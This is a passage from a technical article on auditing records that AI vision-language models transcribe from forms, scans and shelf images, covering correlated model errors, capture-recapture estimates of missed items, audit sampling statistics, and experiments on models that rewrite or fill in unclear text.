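With Yi's error rates the square root is 0.058, so a correlation of 0.3 raises the chance that both models are wrong by 1.7 percentage points, from 0.4% to 2.1%. When the better model makes a mistake, the other is wrong on the same field 48% of the time, compared with 8.7% under independence.

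| Correlation $r$ | Both wrong | Agreement rate ($s=1$) | Errors among accepted fields ($s=1$) | Errors among accepted fields ($s=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 87.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 88.8% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.1% | 91.1% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 93.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Among pairs of equally accurate models, those that share more errors agree more often. A team that tried several such pairs and kept the one with the highest agreement rate would be choosing the pair that shares the most mistakes.

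With these error rates, $r$ can't go above about 0.69, because the two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. At that limit, with $s=1$, 4.6% of the accepted fields are wrong. The better model alone gets 4.4% wrong, so adding the second model doesn't make the accepted fields more accurate.

Two readers' errors can correlate just because some fields are harder than others, even if the readers don't copy each other or share training data. Suppose that one field in ten is hard, and that each reader gets 1% of the easy fields and 40% of the hard ones wrong, independently within each group. Each reader's overall error rate is then 4.9%. If their errors were independent across the whole record, both would be wrong on 0.24% of fields. Instead, both are wrong on 1.6%, and nearly all of those fields are hard ones. The correlation between their errors is 0.29.

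Human typists also repeat each other's mistakes more often than they would by chance. At the error rate in the Japanese transplant registry, a second typist with independent errors would repeat fewer than 1 in 290 of the first typist's mistakes. Double entry missed 11.7% of those mistakes. If the software flagged every mismatch, the second typist must have typed the same wrong value in each missed field, which implies a correlation of at least 0.11 between the two typists' errors. The same calculation gives at least 0.31 when one operator typed the form twice.

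Models may well do worse than typists here, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree substantially even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. To compare pairs of models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines $r$ and $s$ into one number, the share of cases with at least one model wrong in which both give the same wrong answer. With Yi's error rates and $s=0.5$, this share is 1.5% under independence and 9.6% at a correlation of 0.3.

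### Items that every call misses

The same reasoning applies to dropped entries, with objects in place of fields. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, give each object its own chance $q$ that a call to the model reports it. The value of $q$ depends on the model, the prompt and the image. They assume that repeated calls are independent once $q$ is fixed, so the chance that all $K$ calls miss the object is $(1-q)^K$. The expected share of objects missing from every call is the average of this quantity over all the objects:

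$$\text{miss rate after } K \text{ calls} = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-q)^K\right]$$

Suppose that 90% of the products on a shelf have $q=0.99$ and the other 10% have $q=0.1$, perhaps because their labels are tiny. One call misses

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 9.9\%$$

Someone who thought that every product had the same chance of being missed would expect three calls to leave $0.099^3$, or 0.1%. They actually leave

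$$0.9 \times 0.01^3 + 0.1 \times 0.9^3 = 7.3\%$$

The first call finds nearly all the easy products, so 91% of those it misses are hard ones. A second call finds only 18% of the products the first one missed. After ten calls, 3.5% of the products are still missing, and it takes 22 calls to get below 1%. If the hard products had $q=0$, no number of calls would find them.

Very low values of $q$ are realistic. A VLM cuts an image into square patches, turns each into a *visual token*, and accepts only a limited number of tokens. A companion paper, *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026), gives the example of an architectural drawing 11,236 pixels wide. If the whole sheet has to fit within 2,500 tokens, a symbol 74 pixels across shrinks to about 13 pixels, which is 40% of the width of one token. Sending the sheet again gives the model the same 13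 pixels, whereas sending a crop makes the symbol larger and so changes $q$. The other cause of misses in the paper is that a single call has too much to search and report, and smaller crops help with that too.

Repetition works much better against fabricated entries, at least those that vary from call to call. Shi and colleagues give an example with 20 real objects that every call reports and 80 possible false ones that each appear in a call with probability 0.2. One call contains 16 false entries on average. Keeping only the entries that appear in all three calls reduces that average to $80 \times 0.2^3 = 0.64$. But a false entry that appears in nearly every call will survive this filter, just as a product with a tiny label will stay missing.

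### Estimating how many items both lists lack

It may be possible to estimate how many items two lists both lack from how much the lists overlap. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, using a method called *capture-recapture*. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones are in a second catch. Klazar's *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) discusses a version for two proofreaders that the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* notes that Deming and Chandra Sekhar had derived the same estimate in 1949, and that demographers use it to estimate the number of vital events such as births.

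Suppose that a shelf holds $N$ products, and that two readers find each product with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. They then find about $n_1 = p_1N$ and $n_2 = p_2N$ products. If the readers are independent, the number that both find is about $m = p_1p_2N$. Multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third cancels the unknown probabilities:

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{p_1N \cdot p_2N}{p_1p_2N} = N$$

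Klazar proves that if the readers are independent and every item is equally easy to find, the probability that the estimate is within any chosen percentage of the true number approaches 1 as the number of items grows.

Now suppose that one model finds 90 real products, another finds 88, and 85 appear in both lists. The formula gives

$$N = \frac{90 \times 88}{85} = 93.2$$

The two lists together contain 93 different products, so the estimate implies that almost nothing is missing. But the shelf could hold 100 products, including seven that neither model ever detects. The estimate would then be accurate for the products that the models can find, but it would leave out the other seven.

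The standard error does not reveal the problem either. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual variance formula for a slightly adjusted version of the estimate. For these counts, the formula yields a standard error of 0.4, so the true total of 100 is more than 15 standard errors from the estimate.

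Products that are hard to see, but not invisible, also cause this problem. In the earlier example, where 90% of products are easy and 10% are hard, two calls to the model would on average give an estimate of about 92 products for a shelf of 100. The same problem occurs in proofreading. *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, from Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project that digitizes books, says that Pólya's formula underestimates the number of remaining errors if some are harder to find than others, and reports strong evidence of this in the project's own data. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that conclusions from a model that assumes every misprint is equally likely to be found can be "extremely misleading" when some are more likely to be found than others.

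Fabricated entries raise the estimate instead. If the first model also lists five products that don't exist, $n_1$ becomes 95 and the estimate rises to 98. This is closer to the truth only because two unrelated errors partly cancel. Someone therefore has to remove fabricated entries and match the rows of the two lists correctly before using the formula.

Adding a third list is the usual remedy in epidemiology. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because the dependence between two can only be assessed with another. A third list helps with products that some reader sometimes finds. However, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that estimating the total requires an untestable assumption about how the unseen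 items relate to the seen ones, no matter how many lists there are. Models with different assumptions can fit the observed lists equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. They advise giving no estimate if nobody can justify an assumption for the data at hand.

### What disagreement proves

Disagreement supports firmer conclusions than agreement does. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who disagree can't both be entirely right, but if they agree completely, any score is still possible for them.

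Shi and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the number of errors. They define the error $E$ of a report as the number of its fabricated entries plus the number of entries it dropped. Take two lists, $A$ and $B$, and suppose that an entry in $A$ has no partner in $B$. Either the item exists and $B$ dropped it, or it doesn't exist and $A$ fabricated it. One of the lists contains an error in both cases, so counting the entries without partners gives

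$$E(A) + E(B) \ge |A| + |B| - 2m$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the largest number of entries that pair up one to one.

The formal proof also covers lists of points in an image, where two correct reports of an object rarely have identical coordinates. Suppose that a point counts as correct if it lies within a distance $\theta$ of the object. Two correct points for the same object can then be up to $2\theta$ apart, so $m$ has to include all pairs within $2\theta$. Let $n$ be the true number of objects, and let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the numbers that each list gets right. Since there are only $n$ objects, at least $r_A + r_B - n$ of them appear correctly in both lists, and each of these provides a pair. So $m \ge r_A + r_B - n$. List $A$ has $|A| - r_A$ fabricated entries and $n - r_A$ dropped ones, and the same goes for $B$. Therefore

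$$E(A) + E(B) = |A| + |B| - 2(r_A + r_B - n) \ge |A| + |B| - 2m$$

For the lists of 90 and 88 products with 85 in common, the lower bound is $90 + 88 - 170 = 8$. Without checking the shelf, we know that the lists contain at least eight errors between them and that at least one list contains four or more. If the shelf holds 100 products, and one list dropped ten and the other twelve, the true total is 22 errors. The bound misses 14 of them because both lists dropped the same seven products, which count as errors in both lists. The bound also doesn't show which list is worse, and it is zero for any two identical lists, however many errors they contain.

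For fields with a fixed set of answers, Corrada-Emmanuel shows that totals alone can reveal a bad reader. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. One called ten pairs ties and the other called only three ties. Whatever the correct verdicts were, at least one grader must have scored below about 46% on at least one of the three possible verdicts. The same reasoning could flag a model that reads far more "damaged" boxes as ticked than another does on the same forms.

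### Why outputs alone can't certify a record

Shi and colleagues prove that no rule can reliably find the seven missing products from the models' outputs. For example, one shelf might hold 93 products, and a second shelf the same 93 in the same places, plus seven that neither model ever reports. If the extra products don't change what the models write about the others, the models produce the same lists for both shelves, with the same probabilities. A rule that uses only the lists must therefore accept both records equally often. If it accepts the first shelf's complete record 95% of the time, it accepts the second shelf's record, which lacks seven products, just as often.

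Suppose two scenes lead to the same distribution of outputs, but a report is good enough for only one of them. If $\alpha + \beta < 1$, no rule can accept the report with probability at least $1-\beta$ for that scene and at most $\alpha$ for the other. This holds even if the rule is randomized or uses confidence scores, explanations or answers to follow-up questions, as long as these would also be the same for both scenes.

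Agreement between readings can also fail to reveal a missing item that the model occasionally reports. Suppose the second shelf has one extra product, and each call reports it with probability at most $\vartheta$. The chance that at least one of $K$ calls reports it is then at most $K\vartheta$, so any rule's acceptance rates for the two shelves differ by at most $K\vartheta$. With three calls and a 1% chance per call, a rule that accepts the complete record 95% of the time will accept the incomplete one at least 92% of the time.

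The same argument applies to wrong values. If both models misread 10 clamps as 70, their outputs are the same as if the note listed 70. In Yi's trial, two models both mistook a line-break hyphen in "Taibout" for a faded letter and wrote "Taitbout", which the agreement check accepted. It is also impossible to tell from the outputs alone whether a count is too high or too low. A list of 95 entries is two too long if the shelf holds 93 products, but five too short if it holds another seven that no model reports.

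This result is about guarantees, so an agreement check may still remove most errors on ordinary pages. Measuring how many it removes requires comparing accepted entries with their sources.

### Assumptions that would allow a guarantee

A guarantee has to exclude pairs of scenes like the two shelves. Assuming that errors are independent would exclude them, because the overlap between two lists could then be used to estimate how much both miss. But independence is the least plausible assumption for models that look at the same image, because anything that makes an item hard to see affects them all. Shi and colleagues found that 76% to 99% of a model's misses on photographs and scanned pages recurred in every repeated call.

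*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) uses a weaker assumption, that two lists are independent among items with the same measured traits. An analyst could group the products by label size and shelf height and estimate each group separately. This would correct for differences in difficulty associated with those traits. It would not correct for a product hidden behind another, since two models can both find every visible product in its group and still miss it.

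One could also assume that every item has some minimum chance of appearing in each call. If the minimum is 50%, and calls are independent once $q$ is fixed, seven calls will all miss a given item less than 1% of the time. If the minimum is 10%, reaching the same level takes 44 calls. A high minimum is believable for a sharp scan of 21 printed lines, and one can check part of this assumption before the first call by measuring the size of the text in visual tokens. A high minimum isn't believable for a crowded shelf, where glare or another box may hide a product completely.

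Businesses that process the same forms every day can more reasonably assume that new pages resemble old ones. They can measure the error rate among accepted fields on pages that someone has checked, and apply it to the rest. This average can't show that any particular record is correct. The estimate also stops being valid when a new supplier sends a different form, and the agreement rate may not reveal the problem.

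The strongest option is to replace one of the readings with a random sample from the source, which Doerfler and colleagues call an *anchor stream*. They combined hospital reports of breast cancer recurrence with a review of the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients. Random selection meant that being in the sample couldn't depend on being in the reports, so the two sources were independent by design. The first list must not influence who is sampled, and *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample after that list closes so that the sampling plan can't influence the list either.

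Suppose a person searches a random fifth of the bays on the shelf of 100 products without seeing the model's list. The person finds 20 products, 18 of which are among the 90 real products that the model listed. The capture-recapture formula now gives $90 \times 20 / 18 = 100$, even if no model could have reported the ten missing products. The person still has to find everything in the chosen bays, but that is much easier to ensure for a few bays than for the whole shelf.

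## How to sample for fabricated and dropped entries

An audit needs two samples. To find fabricated entries, the checker draws entries from the record and looks for them in the source, and to find dropped entries, the checker draws items from the source, such as products on a shelf, and looks for them in the record. A larger sample of one kind can't replace the other, because a dropped entry isn't in the record and a fabricated entry has no matching item in the source. Alternatively, the checker can take one sample of whole pages or bays and compare everything in both directions.

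### How auditors test a stock count

Financial auditors have the same problem with inventories, since a company may list stock it doesn't have or leave out stock it does have. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 501* (2022), from Britain's audit regulator, requires auditors to make test counts where inventory is material to the accounts. As an example, the auditor traces some items from the count records to the physical stock, and others from the stock to the records. (An edition from September 2025, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 501* (2025), has replaced this text. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board behind the international standard plans to consult on a revision in February 2027.)

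*AS 2510*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of listed companies' auditors, tells auditors to make or observe physical counts because testing the accounting records alone is not enough. It doesn't spell out the two directions, but the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, explains why both matter. An auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. To find unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor can start from shipping documents.

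People who check AI output often check what the model reported but not what it missed. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The usual check, reading some of the postings labeled remote and counting how many really are, would have shown that the label was highly precise. But the model missed 55% of the remote postings. Misses also take more reading to find. Compared with what employers had entered, the model missed about 2,600 remote postings among some 33,000 without the label, so a reader would have to go through about 13 of those to find one miss.

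*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a random sample of 293 records that an AI agent had labeled. Auditors removed 30 labels and added 136 that the agent had omitted. If they had checked only the existing labels, they would have found fewer than a fifth of these errors.

### Listing the source

To sample from the source, the auditor can list places in it, draw a sample of those places, and record every item in each. Sampling items directly would require a complete list of them, which nobody has.

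| Source | Places to list | Where an item on a boundary belongs | Easily forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned page | Squares of a grid | The square with its first character | Margins, stamps, backs of pages |
| Form | Printed lines and boxes, and the space around them | The line on which it starts | Attached sheets, notes at the foot |
| Shelf | Each level of each bay | The level and bay with its left edge | The floor, the top, goods behind other goods |
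| Video | Intervals of, say, 30 seconds | The interval in which the event begins | Gaps between recordings |

The boundary rule assigns each item to exactly one place, so no item has two chances of being selected. The list should also include places that look empty, because a model may have skipped something there.

The list that the auditor samples from must not come from the model. If software detects the rows on a page and the auditor samples from those rows, any line the software missed can't be selected. The scans can also be incomplete. If two sheets go through the scanner together, one will be missing from the images, and only counting the paper sheets will reveal this.

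Suppose a shelf has 12 bays with five levels each, and a person searches 15 of the 60 levels. Those 15 levels hold 40 products, three of which are missing from the record. The estimated drop rate is 3/40, or 7.5%. The person searched a quarter of the levels, so the estimate for the whole shelf is 12 dropped products. Financial auditors scale up in the same way. In an example from the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor checks every twentieth item, finds $3,000 of overstatements in total, and projects $60,000 for all the items.

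The person should record every product on each level drawn. If they picked only one product per level, a product alone on its level would be ten times as likely to be selected as one on a level with ten, and a model probably drops the most products on crowded levels.

Having the checker write down what the source shows before seeing the record also helps, for the same reason that a second typist catches more errors than someone who rereads. In Farahat's audit, the link between pay and a reader's verdicts on remote status was about three times as steep when the reader could see the salary, although the difference was not conclusive.

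### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a checker inspects $n$ randomly chosen fields and finds $x$ errors. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the rate $p_U$ at which a sample would contain $x$ errors or fewer only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

If the checker finds no errors, only the first term remains:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

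The approximation is the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Yi, whose project had two models transcribe a medical directory, sampled the fields that the agreement check had accepted. A person checked one random accepted field from each of 60 columns of text and found no errors. This gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate of $1-0.05^{1/60}$, or 4.9%. Yi's theory predicted an error rate below 0.4%. The sample is consistent with that, but also with a rate ten times as high. If 1% of accepted fields were wrong, 60 checks would still find no errors 55% of the time, and if 2% were wrong, 30% of the time. Supporting the 0.4% figure would take about 750 checks with no errors.

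| Errors found | Upper limit, 60 fields | Upper limit, 300 fields | Upper limit, 750 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% | 0.63% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% | 1.03% |

These limits are one-sided, which suits someone who is only concerned that the rate is too high. A two-sided 95% interval for the 60 fields would have an upper limit of 6.0%.

The 4.9% limit for Yi's sample applies only to the 60 columns, out of 210, that Yi kept because the models agreed well on them and few fields were in dispute. It is also a limit on the average over columns, which equals the rate for all accepted fields only if the columns have similar numbers of accepted fields. Because the check started from accepted fields, it could not have found a doctor whom both models left out.

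Sixty checks can be enough for other purposes. The PCAOB gives 5% "or possibly less" as a reasonable tolerable rate when an auditor wants to rely heavily on a company's internal controls, and 59 clean items are enough to rule out 5%. But that rate is for lapses such as a missing approval, which often leave the accounts correct, whereas each error in a model's record is a wrong value.

The size of the record hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. If 300 sampled fields contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1% whether the record has 10,000 fields or ten million.

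### Errors that bunch on bad pages

The formula assumes that the checker draws fields one by one from the whole record. Drawing pages and checking every field on them is quicker, but errors cluster by page because one crooked scan can affect a dozen fields.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of two fields on the same page. It is 0 if errors fall at random, and 1 if every page is either entirely right or entirely wrong. If each field's error indicator has variance $\sigma^2$, the number of errors on a page with $m$ fields has variance

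$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. With 20 fields per page and $\rho=0.2$, it is $1+19\times0.2=4.8$, so 1,000 fields from 50 pages carry about as much information as 208 fields drawn separately.

| How to check 1,000 fields | Design effect | Equivalent number of separate fields |
|---|---|---|
| 20 on each of 50 pages | 4.8 | 208 |
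| 5 on each of 200 pages | 1.8 | 556 |
| 1 on each of 1,000 pages | 1.0 | 1,000 |

A few bad pages can produce a correlation of 0.2. Suppose one page in 20 has a fifth of its fields wrong and all other pages are perfect. Then $\rho$ is 0.19 and the overall error rate is 1%. A checker who reads 50 whole pages will find no errors about 8% of the time. Applying the rule of three to those 1,000 clean fields, the checker would then put the error rate below 0.3%.

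A sample with no errors gives no information about how strongly errors cluster, so $\rho$ has to be estimated from earlier batches. Another option is to count pages, which requires no assumption about $\rho$. If 50 randomly chosen pages have no errors, then at most 5.8% of all pages contain an error, with 95% confidence. Yi avoided the problem by sampling only one field from each column.

### Where to spend the checks

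Some errors do far more harm than others. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk. A suggested approach for the rest is to divide them into groups of similar items, or *strata*, and sample from each. For a delivery record, this could mean checking every line that lists a controlled drug and a sample of the lines that list packing tape.

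Whether two models agreed is another useful basis for strata. Suppose they agree on 90% of the fields, of which 0.5% are wrong, and that the preferred model is wrong on 15% of the others. A checker who takes 300 fields from each group will find about 46 errors in 600 fields, or 7.8%. That isn't the error rate of the record, because the sample contains far too many disputed fields. Each group's rate needs a weight equal to its share of the record:

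$$0.9\times0.5\% + 0.1\times15\% = 1.95\%$$

An audit sample needs to include agreed fields, even though errors are 30 times as common in disputed ones. Every shared error is in an agreed field, so an audit that skips those fields can't detect the failure that an agreement check is most prone to. The sample also needs to include fields with high confidence scores, because a model can give a wrong entry a high score.

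The most efficient split of the checks follows a rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which makes each group's share proportional to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $N_h$ is the number of fields in the group and $p_h$ is its error rate. In this example, the agreed fields get 64% of the checks because there are so many of them. In Farahat's audit, most of the uncertainty came from the largest group of unflagged postings, where one reading could represent 300 records.

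Correcting the results later also requires sampling every group. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), on the risks of using model labels in research, describes a correction that works however biased the labels are, provided each item's chance of a human check is known and above zero. The audit in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* meets this condition. The auditors checked all 35 records with low-confidence labels and a random sample of 293 from all 1,220 records, including those with confident labels.

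### Correcting the totals that depend on the record

Often people want to know a total, such as the number of units delivered this month, rather than the error rate. Fixing the errors found in the sample barely improves the total, because the same kinds of errors remain in the other records. In the study of agent skills, the unaudited records kept the agent's labels. The auditors had added a net 106 labels to 293 records, so the other 902 probably still lacked about 330.

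The *difference estimator*, which dates from the 1970s, applies the average error in the sample to the whole record. Let $\hat y_i$ be the number of units recorded for delivery note $i$ and $y_i$ the number that a person finds by reading the whole note. For $N$ notes and a random sample $s$ of $n$ of them,

$$\hat Y = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i\in s}(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

Suppose 10,000 notes have a recorded total of 600,000 units. A person reads 400 random notes and finds on average 1.5 more units per note than the model recorded, mostly because of dropped lines. The corrected total is 615,000. The differences have a standard deviation $S_e$ of 12 units, which gives a standard error of

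$$N\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{S_e^2}{n}} = 10{,}000\sqrt{0.96\times\frac{144}{400}} \approx 5{,}900$$

The 95% interval is therefore about 603,500 to 626,500. If the person had ignored the model's record and scaled up the 400 true totals, which have a standard deviation of 40, the interval would be more than three times as wide. The record narrows the interval despite its errors because it captures most of the variation between notes.

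If some notes had a higher chance of selection than others, each difference gets a weight of one over its note's chance of selection instead of $N/n$. As *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) explains, the estimator is unbiased even if the predictions are bad, as long as they don't depend on the sample. The interval is less reliable when large errors are rare. If one note in 2,000 has a quantity of 10 recorded as 7,000, a sample of 400 will usually contain no such note, so the correction will be too small and the interval too narrow.

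The sample must consist of whole notes. A sample of recorded lines would correct invented and altered quantities but never add a dropped one.

Machine learning researchers use the same formula under the name *prediction-powered inference*. The paper that introduced the name, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), identifies its estimator of a mean as the difference estimator. Mozer (2026) gives the algebra in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a factor $\lambda$ that approaches 0 when they are poor, so a bad model does little harm to the estimate. Prediction-powered inference also covers quantities such as regression coefficients. For stratified audits, *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a version with survey weights.

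A correction for the whole record can fail for parts of it. Suppose half the notes are handwritten and half are printed, and the model drops three units from each handwritten note and none from the printed ones. Adding the average correction of 1.5 units to every note makes the overall total right, but leaves the handwritten notes 1.5 units too low and makes the printed ones 1.5 units too high. Any comparison between them is still off by three units. Mozer shows that more sampling doesn't reduce this bias. Each group needs its own correction, estimated from its own sample.

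In Farahat's data, the remote postings that the model missed paid about 8% more than those it caught in the same group of postings. This was because the model caught jobs that announced remote work at the top of a short posting and missed those that mentioned it once in a long one. The estimated pay premium for remote work was nearly 40% too low. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but assigned them at random, two thirds of the bias disappeared. The equivalent in a warehouse would be a model that drops lines mainly from long delivery notes, which tend to be for large orders.

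### Testing the checker

All these limits assume that the checker notices every error in the sample. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may fail to recognize misstatements in the documents examined, which would make the procedure ineffective even if it covered every item. (Amendments to the paragraph containing this warning take effect on December 15, 2026.) A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because the checker can miss errors in the added entries too.

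To estimate how many errors a checker misses, someone plants errors in a copy of the record by altering some quantities, inserting a few invented rows and deleting some genuine ones, and keeps a list of the changes. The checker works through the copy without knowing which errors are planted. If the checker catches 45 of 50, the estimated miss rate is 10%, though with so few planted errors the true rate could be as high as 20%.

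If the true error rate is $p$ and a checker catches a share $d$ of the errors, the checker will find errors at a rate of $dp$. Dividing the upper limit by $d$ corrects for the missed errors. If Yi's checker caught 80% of errors, the limit for the 60 clean fields would rise from 4.9% to 6.1%.

The planted errors have to resemble the model's own, such as a 10 changed to 70. Replacing "hose clamp" with an unrelated word is too obvious to be a useful test. Realistic deletions are harder to make, because the model was able to read every row available to delete. The rows it really dropped are probably fainter or in odder places, and a person will miss more of those. Planted errors also don't test ambiguous writing, such as a 1 that looks like a 7 to every reader.

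Checkers also report errors that aren't real, so someone should compare every reported error with the source again. In Farahat's data, 86% of the apparent false positives were jobs that the posting's text described as remote, and the employer's entry was wrong.

Someone who gains from the errors, such as a supplier who bills for undelivered goods or an employee who takes stock home, will put the false entries where nobody looks. If the audit always covers notes above $1,000, the false entries will be for smaller amounts, such as $900. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* page reminds auditors that they must build some unpredictability into their procedures, for example by selecting items outside the usual range or arriving unannounced. An archived PCAOB standard suggests observing inventory on unexpected dates or at unexpected locations.

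The sample from a model's record should therefore be drawn with a random number generator after the record is final, and nobody who handles the goods should be able to learn the selection beforehand. Taking every twentieth form is predictable to anyone who knows the starting point. The PCAOB also accepts haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a pattern. But each item's chance of selection is then unknown, so the limits and corrections above don't apply.

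### A plan for 10,000 delivery forms

Suppose a company has 10,000 paper delivery forms with 20 fields each: the supplier, the date, and six lines that each have a part number, description and quantity. Two models read every form. They agree on 88% of the fields, and a person settles the rest. The company will release the record if at most 0.5% of the agreed fields are wrong and at most 2% of the forms have a dropped entry.

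The audit begins with software matching the numbers on the paper forms to those in the record. This takes a few seconds and finds forms that nobody scanned and records that have no form. Two typists then enter in full the 200 forms with the most valuable goods. That leaves 9,800 forms with 196,000 fields, of which about 172,500 agreed and a person settled the other 23,500.

After the record is final, a random number generator draws three samples from these forms:

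| Sample | Size | Passes with at most | Upper limit if it just passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed fields | 2,000 fields | 3 wrong fields | 0.48% of fields |
| Fields settled by a person | 400 fields | 4 wrong fields | 2.8% of fields |
| Whole forms, for dropped entries | 400 forms | 2 forms with a dropped entry | 2.0% of forms |

For the two samples of fields, the checker sees the form and the position of the field and types the value, which software then compares with the record. Both samples are drawn from the full list of fields, not from a few selected forms, so bunching doesn't affect the limits. For the 400 whole forms, the checker types everything on the paper, including notes in the margin. There is no need to guess $\rho$ for this sample because it counts forms, not fields.

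The limits assume that checkers catch at least 80% of errors. To test this, the company plants 100 wrong values among the fields to check and, for 100 of the 400 forms, deletes one line from the comparison copy. The checkers must catch at least 87 of each hundred for the company to be 95% confident that they catch at least 80% of errors like these. Each limit in the table combines this result with a 95% confidence limit on the errors found, so it holds with at least 90% confidence.

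The company could sample only 750 agreed fields if it allowed no errors. But a record with a true error rate of 0.1%, well within the target, would then fail about half the time, even with checkers who catch only 90% of errors. With 2,000 fields and three errors allowed, the same record would pass 89% of the time.

The audit takes about 18,500 readings of single fields, or 9% of what it would take to type every form once. The 400 whole forms also supply the differences for correcting the total number of units. Records at the limits for passing would still have about 830 agreed fields that are wrong and about 190 forms that lack an entry. That may be acceptable for reordering packing tape but not for tracing a recalled medicine.

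If a sample fails, the company should first look for a common cause. If three of the errors come from one supplier's new form, for example, the company can have people retype all of that supplier's forms and draw a fresh sample from the others. If the errors have no common cause, people have to review the whole group that failed. The company should investigate an invented delivery even if the counts pass, because it may be fraud. The company must not keep drawing new samples from the same record until one passes. A record with an error rate right at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing each time, and up to a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

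## Experiments with altered and damaged documents

An audit counts errors but doesn't show what causes them. To study causes, researchers change or hide part of a page and check whether the model's output matches what the page now shows.

These experiments test two different failures. The first is overriding legible text, as when a delivery note clearly says "hose clmap" and the model writes "hose clamp". The second is filling a gap, as when a coffee stain completely covers a quantity and the model writes 10 instead of leaving a blank or marking the value as illegible. The invented 10 is harder to catch because nothing on the page contradicts it, whereas a checker who goes back to the page can see that "clamp" differs from the original.

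Correcting "clmap" to "clamp" does no harm in a warehouse, but a model that corrects spelling may also alter an unusual surname or a part number.

### Overriding legible text

For *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon built FaithC4, a test of overriding. They typeset web text as 1,455 dense single pages: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They made several altered versions of each page, changing about 5% of the characters in each version. In one, they shuffled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". They left this version out for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. In another they replaced characters with similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), and in another with random ones ("xkpmewqi"). The correct answer is the altered text, which is printed as sharply as the rest of the page.

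The experiment covered eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs specialized in reading documents and two traditional OCR engines. The prompt for the general models asked for all the text and didn't mention misspellings. The table shows how many percentage points each alteration added to a system's word error rate on English pages, compared with the originals.

| Systems | Shuffled letters | Look-alike letters | Random letters |
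|---|---|---|---|
| Two traditional engines | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| Five specialized VLMs | 0.61 to 3.42 | 0.84 to 2.48 | 0.10 to 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (general) | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Seven other general VLMs | 0.97 to 6.90 | 1.65 to 6.77 | 0.59 to 3.21 |

An English page has about 600 words, so the largest increase, for InternVL3.5-4B, is about 41 more errors per page. The traditional engines made about one to four more.

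Gemini 3 Flash did as well as the traditional engines, so rewriting isn't inevitable in a general-purpose VLM. Testing on clean pages alone would not have revealed its advantage over Qwen3.5-4B, because both models got 0.35% of the words on those pages wrong. Shuffled letters added 2.3 percentage points to Qwen's word error rate but only 0.1 to Gemini's. Gardella and colleagues, who saw VLMs invent plausible text on archive pages, point out that most reading benchmarks use clean modern documents. High scores on these benchmarks may partly reflect skill at predicting text.

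The ranking by type of system holds less consistently in the other languages. In Chinese, the general model Qwen3-VL-4B made no more errors on altered pages than on clean ones. In Korean, random characters added 3.6 percentage points to the error rate of Tesseract, a traditional engine that already got about 40% of words wrong on clean pages. The other traditional engine, docTR, supports neither language.

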